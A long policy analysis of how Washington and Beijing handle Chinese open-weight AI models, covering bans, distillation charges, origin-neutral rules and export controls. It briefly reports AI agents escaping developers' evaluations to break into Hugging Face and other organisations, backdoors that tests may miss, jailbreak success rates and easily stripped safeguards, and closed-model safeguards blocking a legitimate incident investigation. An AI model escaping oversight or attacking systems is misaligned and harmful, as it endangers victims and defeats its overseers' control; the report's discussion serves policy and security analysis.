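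Another of their warnings is a weaker argument for restricting use. They describe Chinese open-weight models that can write complete hacking programs, and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Criminals can download such a model whether or not Airbnb uses one, so a rule for American contractors would not help against them, although better defences would.

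The precedents are also a selected group, because Washington eventually decided to restrict products from all three companies. They show what a late decision costs, but not how often early warnings about cheap foreign products turn out to be right. The $5 billion is the cost of taking a precaution late and does not measure any damage that China did through the equipment.

### What the chairmen would ban and what they would have companies disclose

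The report has 12 recommendations in five groups:

- "Build the American Alternative" covers support for open-weight models made in the United States.
- "Know What Is Running" is about finding out which models are inside which products.
- "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" deals with cybersecurity.
- "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" is aimed at developers that copy American models' abilities.
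- "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies" covers lasting rules and coordination abroad.

The proposed bans apply to the government and to some critical infrastructure. Other businesses would face disclosure.

| Where the Chinese model is used | What the chairmen propose |
|---|---|
| Federal systems | A ban, with a narrow waiver process |
| Work on federal contracts | A ban, with a narrow waiver process |
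| High-risk functions in critical infrastructure | A ban |
| Other private products | Disclosure, through a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials |

A provenance standard would give developers a common way to record where a model came from, including any older model it was built on. An AI bill of materials would list the AI components in a product. Both would help agencies subject to the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, because many vendors do not know what their own products contain. The proposed ban would be broader than that order because it would cover every Chinese developer.

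The chairmen's proposal would still let Airbnb answer its guests with a Chinese model. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a limited number of Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The chairmen may have stopped short of a general ban because it would have forced many companies to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

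Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, also wants to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he warned that open-weight Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". If Cotton is right about audits, disclosure will only partly protect private buyers. A hospital could learn from a bill of materials that its software contains a Chinese model and still not know whether the model is safe.

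### The charge that China's progress was taken from American models

The chairmen also argue that Chinese developers have come so close to the frontier because Beijing is "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They rely partly on a joint advisory about distillation that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued on September 8, 2026.

The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They say the six firms extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms allegedly violated the American companies' terms of use and used intermediaries that hid their identities. The agencies believe distillation is the core of the firms' development strategy and that the Chinese government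 was "likely" aware of it.

Mahmood (2026), who testified to the House select committee in April for the America First Policy Institute, accused China of directing the copying, not just knowing about it. He described China's own "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities". An article in Just Security connects this charge to national security. It argues that laboratories that copy a frontier model avoid the computing, engineering and safety costs of making one, and so undermine the business that pays for American leadership. The copied abilities may then reach China's military and intelligence services. On this view, a company that buys a cheap Chinese model rewards the copying.

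A commentary from Fudan University (2026) questions the motive behind a White House memo on distillation. It argues that Washington wants to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. That may well be true, but Washington's motive does not show whether the copying took place.

Some American specialists accept that copying takes place but doubt that it explains the results. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps mainly with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show a model worked examples after training it on vast amounts of text. A developer might collect about a million prompts with good answers, and answers from a stronger model are most useful when the developer's own model is entering a new field,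 such as research physics. Much work remains after that, including reinforcement learning, in which developers let the model attempt tasks and reward its successes. Using the strongest American models as teachers throughout reinforcement learning would cost too much and, he thinks, bring only a modest gain. Distillation now accounts for less of a model's final ability because reinforcement learning accounts for more. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

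Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, similarly did not think the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 "can be explained away by distillation" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). His opinion deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the Chinese firms allegedly copied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*). He called the model "somewhat distilled" and put it at least four months, and probably six, behind the best closed models.

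The two sides contradict each other most directly on Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained the model using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert, writing before the advisory, thought that Fable 5 had appeared too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have seen account records that Lambert could not, while he knows more about what such data adds to a finished model. Both could be right if Moonshot took a lot of data but gained little from it. The number of tokens extracted is weak evidence of how much they improved the model.

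The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two cannot have contributed to the R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025, though they may have helped with later DeepSeek models. The mistake doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it weakens the claim that copying explains DeepSeek's breakthrough.

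In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert distinguishes distillation from its abuse. Developers everywhere distil models. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones, and Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". Lambert wants to stop companies from using false identities or tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. But he fears that a broad crackdown could amount to a ban on Chinese open models in the United States, and that academics and small companies would suffer most. He also cites the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may keep Chinese laboratories dependent on American ones, so that cutting them off would force them to learn how to lead.

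Even if every allegation is true, copying does not make a model more dangerous to its users, because learning a coding skill from Claude does not cause a model to send their files to Beijing. The allegations are a much stronger argument for penalizing the developers than for restricting their customers. The agencies addressed their three immediate recommendations to American AI companies, advising them to detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence. A commentary in Lawfare predicts that government efforts will have limited effect because grey-market sellers will adapt to anything short of an outright ban on access.

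The main penalty under discussion is placement on the Entity List. The administration had approved a listing for DeepSeek but then held it back. In late July 2026, after White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covert distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Uren thought some listings seemed certain. Those statements were only threats, and in November the chairmen were still calling on Washington to impose penalties. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, which Remler overlooks when he writes that Washington has sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024. A listing would not forbid Americans to download a company's models, since it restricts only exports to the company.

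### How a downloaded model differs from telecoms equipment

The fear about Huawei was largely about what a supplier can do after the sale. Huawei updates the software on its equipment, so a carrier has to trust Huawei for as long as it uses the equipment. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over a copy that a company runs on its own secure machine. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights.

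| | Telecoms equipment | Developer's app or API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker change it later? | Yes, through updates | Yes, at any time | No |
| Can the maker cut off the user? | It can stop updates and spare parts | Yes | No, but it can stop publishing new versions |
| Can inspectors find it? | Usually, by visiting the site | Often, from network traffic | Often not, especially if someone has renamed it |
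| What does removal take? | Crews and new equipment | A new supplier and fresh tests | A new file and fresh tests |

The comparison with Huawei therefore works well for a Chinese app or API, but much less well for a self-hosted model. If a self-hosted model contains a backdoor, though, it is worse than Huawei equipment in two ways, because the user cannot simply remove the compromised part and nobody can recall all the copies.

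Removing Chinese models looks far cheaper than removing telecoms equipment was. Smalley reports the chairmen's warning that it would take several years and billions of dollars, but their foreword says that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash gave them a similar estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that the company could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. But DoorDash employs many skilled engineers. A small water utility that bought its software from a vendor might take longer, or might never discover that it had anything to replace.

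Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, defends the comparison on commercial grounds. She argues that Chinese companies give the weights away, then sell the technology used with them and gain a dependent customer. The risk of dependence is greatest when the customer also buys Chinese cloud services or chips, and much smaller when an American company runs a Chinese model on American servers.

The chairmen's fourth step, that governments should act early, depends on whether the loss from restricting a tool now is smaller than the expected loss from waiting. That expected loss is the probability that the tool will have to be removed, multiplied by the combined loss from removing it and from any harm it does in the meantime. The Huawei precedent suggests that this combined loss would be high. Self-hosted models are probably easier to remove, and restricting them early can mean a large loss.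 In July 2026, for example, the American company Hugging Face needed to analyse an attack on its own systems, but the safety guardrails on leading closed models blocked the work. It ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware instead and, Uren reports, finished in hours what usually takes days.

The result is different for a defence contractor or a power grid operator. A hidden flaw in their systems could do grave harm, which raises L, and they can usually afford an American model, which lowers E. The chairmen's proposed bans cover roughly these users, and the case for a ban is much stronger for them than for a company that uses a Chinese model to sort customer complaints.

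## The case for judging AI tools by their risks and not by their origin

An office that runs a Chinese model on its own server takes a much smaller risk than a programmer who pastes company code into a Chinese chatbot, although both use Chinese AI. Supporters of origin-neutral rules therefore want governments to judge a tool by where it runs, what data and systems it can reach and how it performs in tests, and to apply the same standard to every supplier. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that safety rules that work for American models should be good enough for foreign ones.

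### Why hosting and access matter

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in the War on the Rocks article *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that each API request contains the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API therefore sends pieces of its own code to China with every request.

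The harm a model can do also depends on what its user lets it do. A model that drafts a reply for an employee to check can do little damage by itself, but one that works as an agent, with passwords and the power to run commands, can do a great deal, whichever country it comes from.

In July 2026, agents built on American models broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the largest website for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the break-in happened during an evaluation of its own models, for which it had turned off their safeguards. Anthropic then reported that its models had also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. According to Just Security, both companies discovered the breaches only days or weeks later. A rule against Chinese models would not have prevented any of these attacks. But the models escaped from their developers' tests,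 so the incidents are weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary customer.

### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

After the break-in, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to learn quickly what the intruder had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

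The team then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. Within hours they had reconstructed the order of events, found out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Neither the log nor the credentials in it left the company.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that Hugging Face used a version of GLM 5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. A Chinese company trained the model, an American company altered it, and another American company ran it in-house. Officials who write a rule based on nationality would have to decide whether the compressed version still counts as Chinese AI.

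Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concludes from the case that the United States should not ban foreign open-weight models outright. He argues that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese models, because they cost less, run on the user's own hardware and have proved capable at security work. He thinks these models fill a gap left by the leading American laboratories.

This is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular, because Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself and that would accept the material. An American open-weight model of equal strength would have worked, and a closed one might have too if its maker had cleared the company in advance for security work. Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable self-hosted model before an incident, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards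 on hosted models.

Weak safeguards also help attackers. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that in US government tests one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reported that the House committees that investigated Airbnb were examining whether American defenders had to choose between restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

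### What a broad ban would cost

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials floated several broad measures, including the use of emergency economic powers against transactions involving Chinese models. In one of two industry letters sent in response, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on July 22 that cutting off models available abroad would be a "tax on intelligence" that would fall on American start-ups but not on their foreign competitors. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that the signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The figure covers all open-weight models, so it does not show how many start-ups depend on Chinese ones.

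More than 200 organisations signed the second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They do not mention China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for them, so all three gain from free models, whatever country they come from.

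Anthropic did not sign, although it too opposes a blanket ban. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred targeted controls based on a model's capability and the risk of misuse. The House chairmen's later proposal would also leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. The cost to start-ups is therefore a strong objection to a market-wide ban but a much weaker one to the chairmen's plan.

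### What origin-neutral rules would require

A workable set of rules would combine four kinds of requirement, because each leaves a gap:

| Requirement | What it would mean in practice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting conditions | Sensitive data stays on servers that a hostile government cannot reach | Faults inside the model |
| Testing | Every sufficiently capable model passes the same safety tests before release and further tests afterwards | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |
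| Limits on access | The user gives a model only the data and permissions that its task needs | Harm done within those permissions |
| Disclosure | Vendors name the underlying model and say where they process data | Buyers who do not read the label or do not care |

Fedasiuk's hosting rule would bar federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using any model that processes data on servers in a "foreign adversary" country, or on servers accessible from one. The rule depends on the server's location, not the developer's nationality, so a contractor could run Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines in Virginia but could not use an American product that forwards queries to China. The rule is not completely neutral, however, because Washington decides which countries are adversaries.

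Just Security proposes testing whether every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, can carry out dangerous hacking, help with biological weapons or escape human control. A model that passed could enter the American market, and the authorities could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. The tester might be CAISI, an industry body under government supervision or, eventually, an international agency. China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit their models for content screening before offering them to the Chinese public.

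Chinese and American models can get different results on the same safety test. Fedasiuk would set minimum safety scores for any model that American cloud companies distribute, and he expects many Chinese models to fail. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Under a rule that ignored origin, DeepSeek could improve its safeguards and apply again, which a ban on Chinese developers would not allow.

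Withdrawal would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after it has passed its tests, and Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that this is quick and easy.

Disclosure has support on both sides, since the House chairmen also want vendors to list the models in their products. Fedasiuk compares it to a nutrition label and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could require it. He expects it to "catch the negligent, not the indifferent", because most users who care mainly about price will not change what they use.

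### The free-speech objection to banning published weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department, argues that this protection limits the government's power to stop people from publishing and using open models.

The argument goes back to a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. A federal appeals court sided with him, reasoning that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, but other courts adopted the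 reasoning. If a model's weights are like source code, then by this reasoning a ban on publishing them is a ban on speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison between model weights and source code. People read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that control a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot understand them by looking at them. He concedes that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game because nobody reads its machine code. Another commentator, writing in Lawfare, goes further and argues that laws aimed at language models regulate "pure speech" and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to survive.

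The courts have not yet settled the matter. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball, who called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and was still looking for good test cases in 2026.

The strength of the objection depends on the measure. An agency that declines to buy DeepSeek's products doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and Schnapper-Casteras accepts that the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A law that stopped Americans from hosting or downloading published weights would be much easier to challenge. The government could cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. But the Court relied on the fact that TikTok collected Americans' data. A self-hosted model sends no data to China, so the government would need another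 reason, such as the danger of a backdoor.

Origin-neutral rules could also face a free-speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

### Restrictions on American AI: Copilot and Anthropic

The US House of Representatives has already applied something close to an origin-neutral rule to American products. It barred staff from using the free version of ChatGPT in June 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*. In March 2024 it also barred Microsoft's Copilot. The House's cybersecurity office feared that Copilot would leak data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024).

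Microsoft promised a more secure version of Copilot for government. In September 2025 the House allowed Copilot with "heightened legal and data protections" and up to 6,000 licences for a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). House officials had objected to a particular risk, and they approved the tool after Microsoft had addressed it. DeepSeek would find it much harder to win approval this way, because Beijing could order it to break a similar promise.

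The government's action against Anthropic also had nothing to do with foreign origin, but it is a poor model for judging risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts, with opposite results.

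On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one label that the government had applied to Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge examined the technology and found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also failed to show that it had considered less intrusive measures.

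On September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld the other label, issued under FASCSA, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Origin-neutral rules need published criteria and a real right of appeal to keep officials from punishing suppliers they dislike.

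### The restrictionists' reply

One point in the San Francisco ruling also helps the case for judging tools by their origin. The judge observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection. A buyer therefore has to consider whether a supplier would want to do so or could be forced to.

Supporters of restrictions answer that regulators should consider a developer's country because it is evidence about a danger that tests can miss. A model with a backdoor can pass standard safety tests, and Fedasiuk, who opposes a blanket ban, accepts that no certification can rule one out. Chinese law also lets the state demand a developer's help.

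Supporters of origin-neutral rules can reply that hosting conditions and limits on access protect against backdoors that nobody has found. A model on an isolated machine cannot send files to Beijing, even if its developer built it to do so. Supporters could also assess every supplier on whether a hostile government can compel it to act against its customers. Australia used roughly this reasoning when it removed both DeepSeek and Russia's Kaspersky from government systems. But no Chinese developer could meet that criterion by improving its model, so the rule would work much like a ban based on origin.

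Isolation also protects less when the model's output leaves the machine. A model that writes control software for a power company could leave a flaw in the code even with no internet connection. The company would have to review the code thoroughly, as it should with any model's work. If it lacks the resources to do so, it has a sound reason to avoid a developer that Beijing can give orders to.

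## The case for promoting domestic AI in Washington, Beijing and third countries

Supporters of promoting domestic AI think governments should make sure that a power company that decides against a Chinese model has an alternative, preferably one it can afford and run on its own machines. They want the state to speed up the use of AI throughout the economy and steer buyers towards tools made at home or by allies. The means include subsidies, government purchases, diplomacy and, in some countries, barriers to foreign products.

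Advocates of promoting domestic AI make two arguments. The first is that a country gains from AI only when its hospitals, factories and offices use it, so a slow adopter can fall behind even if its laboratories are excellent. The second is that users bring a supplier revenue, practical experience and developers who know its tools, so a country that quickly adopts a rival's AI makes the rival stronger. Only the second argument is a reason to prefer AI from a particular country, because the first applies to any good AI.

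### American adoption and exports

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI, in which "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan treats slow adoption by large organisations, more than a lack of good models, as the main obstacle. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and access to frontier models for every federal employee whose work would benefit. It also asks defence and intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption in the United States with adoption in rival countries.

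The government then used its buying power. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Google offered its chatbot for 47 cents. The companies bore most of the cost, presumably because an office that has trained its staff on one chatbot is likely to keep paying for it.

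On the day the plan came out, President Trump also signed an executive order to promote exports of the American AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. The plan's rationale is that if American companies do not meet foreign demand for AI, Chinese companies will.

Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes how the programme works. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of every kind.)

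1. Companies form a consortium and offer a package with every layer of the stack: hardware, data handling, models, security and applications.
2. The Commerce Department picks the packages it will promote. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026.
3. American commercial diplomats offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu".
4. The chosen packages get faster export-control reviews, support from government to government, and priority when federal agencies consider financing.

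The software company Salesforce, for example, is selling AI agents that use its own and other companies' models and run on cloud servers in the United States. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. That change suits customers who want only one layer, but it weakens the original idea of selling a complete American system.

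IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme by July, three times as many as it expected. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called the contest "a race America has to win". Officials worried that they had too few staff for the work. In August the State Department added its own programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

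The programme helps the United States compete with China only when a customer would otherwise have bought Chinese AI or gone without, so a large number of applications does not show that it is winning customers from China. Selling Salesforce's agents to an American bank's London branch that would have bought them anyway adds nothing to American influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and to keep it from becoming a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

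Washington's goal of selling American technology abroad also conflicts with its goal of keeping chips from China. A data centre in Malaysia can legally buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. In November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026). The bureau said in the same announcement that it was committed to global adoption of American technology. Foreign buyers of American chips must therefore accept American conditions on who may use them.

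### American open-weight models

Customers who want to download a model and change it have little use for exports of closed models, and they often choose Chinese ones. The Action Plan therefore calls for leading open models "founded on American values", on the grounds that open models could become world standards in research and in parts of business. The House committee chairmen who want to bar Chinese models from federal systems also ask for support for American alternatives, since a ban harms users less when a good substitute exists.

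In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged a combined $152 million to the research institute Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary review scheme for powerful models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says the omission may be a sign that the administration wants more open models from American companies. But Tech Policy Press points out that the exemption seems to cover Chinese open models too, so it gives American developers no advantage over them.

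The most detailed proposal for a steady supply of American open models comes from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, starts from the complaint that American open releases are voluntary and irregular. A start-up cannot know whether an American open model will have a successor, so it builds its product on Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

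Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to coordinate, so the leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The three propose that a laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Any company with servers could then host the models, and competition among hosts would push prices down towards the cost of computing, as it already does for Chinese models.

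This scheme is attractive because laboratories could meet its terms with models well behind their best. According to Artificial Analysis' October scores, an American laboratory could have overtaken every downloadable Chinese model by releasing the weights of a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

It is less clear whether any laboratory would accept. The safe harbour is optional, so laboratories would join only if they valued legal protection more than the sales they would lose to free copies of their own models. They keep even older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and published weights would let a Chinese developer study and build on a model directly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also reports a safety objection from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who considers open-weight models harder to keep safe because developers lose control of them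 on release. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, reply that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Both can be right, since Anthropic would profit from rules that handicap its open competitors even if its safety concern is sound. The independent evaluation in the Manhattan Institute's proposal addresses part of that concern, but a mistaken release still could not be reversed.

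Brookings also warns that if American regulation penalises open-weight models, developers elsewhere will lead in them. This is a strong argument against rules that burden only American developers, but a much weaker one against tests that every model must pass before American companies may host it.

### "AI Plus" and China's support for open models

China's main adoption policy is called "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan sets a target "penetration rate" for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets are hard to check because the plan does not define what counts as use.

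Beijing justifies promoting domestic AI partly by its rivalry with the United States. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and for hardware and software that China controls itself. American chip controls make his case more persuasive because they show that a foreign government can stop its companies from supplying China.

Local governments help to pay for adoption. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for companies that rent computing power, use AI models or buy training data. The AI Plus plan also supports open releases, for instance by encouraging universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' achievements. In August 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued an action plan for 2026 to 2030 to help digital and AI companies compete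 abroad. The Trivium China Podcast noted that the plan also contains pointed language about companies that behave badly in foreign markets.

Private companies and the state both contributed to China's lead in open models. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which was publishing weights before the AI Plus plan existed. Official support came after private companies had shown that free models could win users abroad, and it probably made other companies more confident that Beijing would approve of them releasing open models.

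### Why American chatbots are absent from China

Other rules leave the public in mainland China with almost no legal alternative to Chinese chatbots, so the AI Plus plan does not need to include an instruction to choose them. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public there a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The service must uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions on matters it should decline to discuss.

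The same standard applies to Chinese companies that build public services on another developer's model. They must use a registered model, so they cannot offer GPT under a Chinese brand. If a foreign service reaches the Chinese public without complying, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked.

The rules set the same test for Chinese and foreign developers, but in practice they exclude American chatbots, whose makers would have to censor answers about Chinese politics to pass. Foreign manufacturers have turned to local partners instead. Samsung used Baidu's AI in the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 phones, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China.

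The measures do not cover companies that use AI only internally, but the suppliers often refuse to serve them. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate, citing legal and security risks. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot buy access to Claude, even though Singapore allows it. Even if Beijing dropped its registration rules, most Chinese users would still be unable to open an account.

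Beijing also limits American hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and to remove any already installed if the building was less than 30% complete. This pushes Chinese demand towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, while the United States already withholds its best chips from China.

### The draft export controls of October 16, 2026

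After promoting its models abroad, Beijing proposed in October 2026 to control how they are exported. The commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require companies to get permission to export the other 26.

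荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Southern Window, sets out the thresholds. A large model's core technology falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Training on what Chinese law calls "important data" also brings a model under the restrictions, and training on "core data", the most sensitive class, would make exporting it illegal. Agents have separate tests, including one for systems that can split a task into 20 or more steps with high accuracy and another for systems in which at least 60 agents work together.

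A model above a threshold could still reach foreigners in several ways:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use the model through an app, website or API | Not covered |
| Has already published the weights | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Simplified licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Simplified licence |
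| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Full licence |
| Sells or licenses the underlying technology to a foreign company | Full licence |
| Exports a high-performing agent made for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions could still be exported freely. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is just as large but closed, so it would not qualify for the exemption for published models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, meets the ranking condition but would be exempt because anyone can already download it.

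The draft adds a licensing step for new releases. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that licences for open-source releases would be automatic, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22. An automatic licence is a small burden for a developer, but once companies have to report each release, officials know about releases in advance and could later make approval harder without building a new system. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, and the public could comment until November 15.

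Beijing has several plausible reasons to restrict what it promoted, and the one it gives most prominently is misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the commerce ministry wants to stop the spread of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, and that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Beijing by showing what AI could add to cyberattacks. In line with this concern, the draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws.

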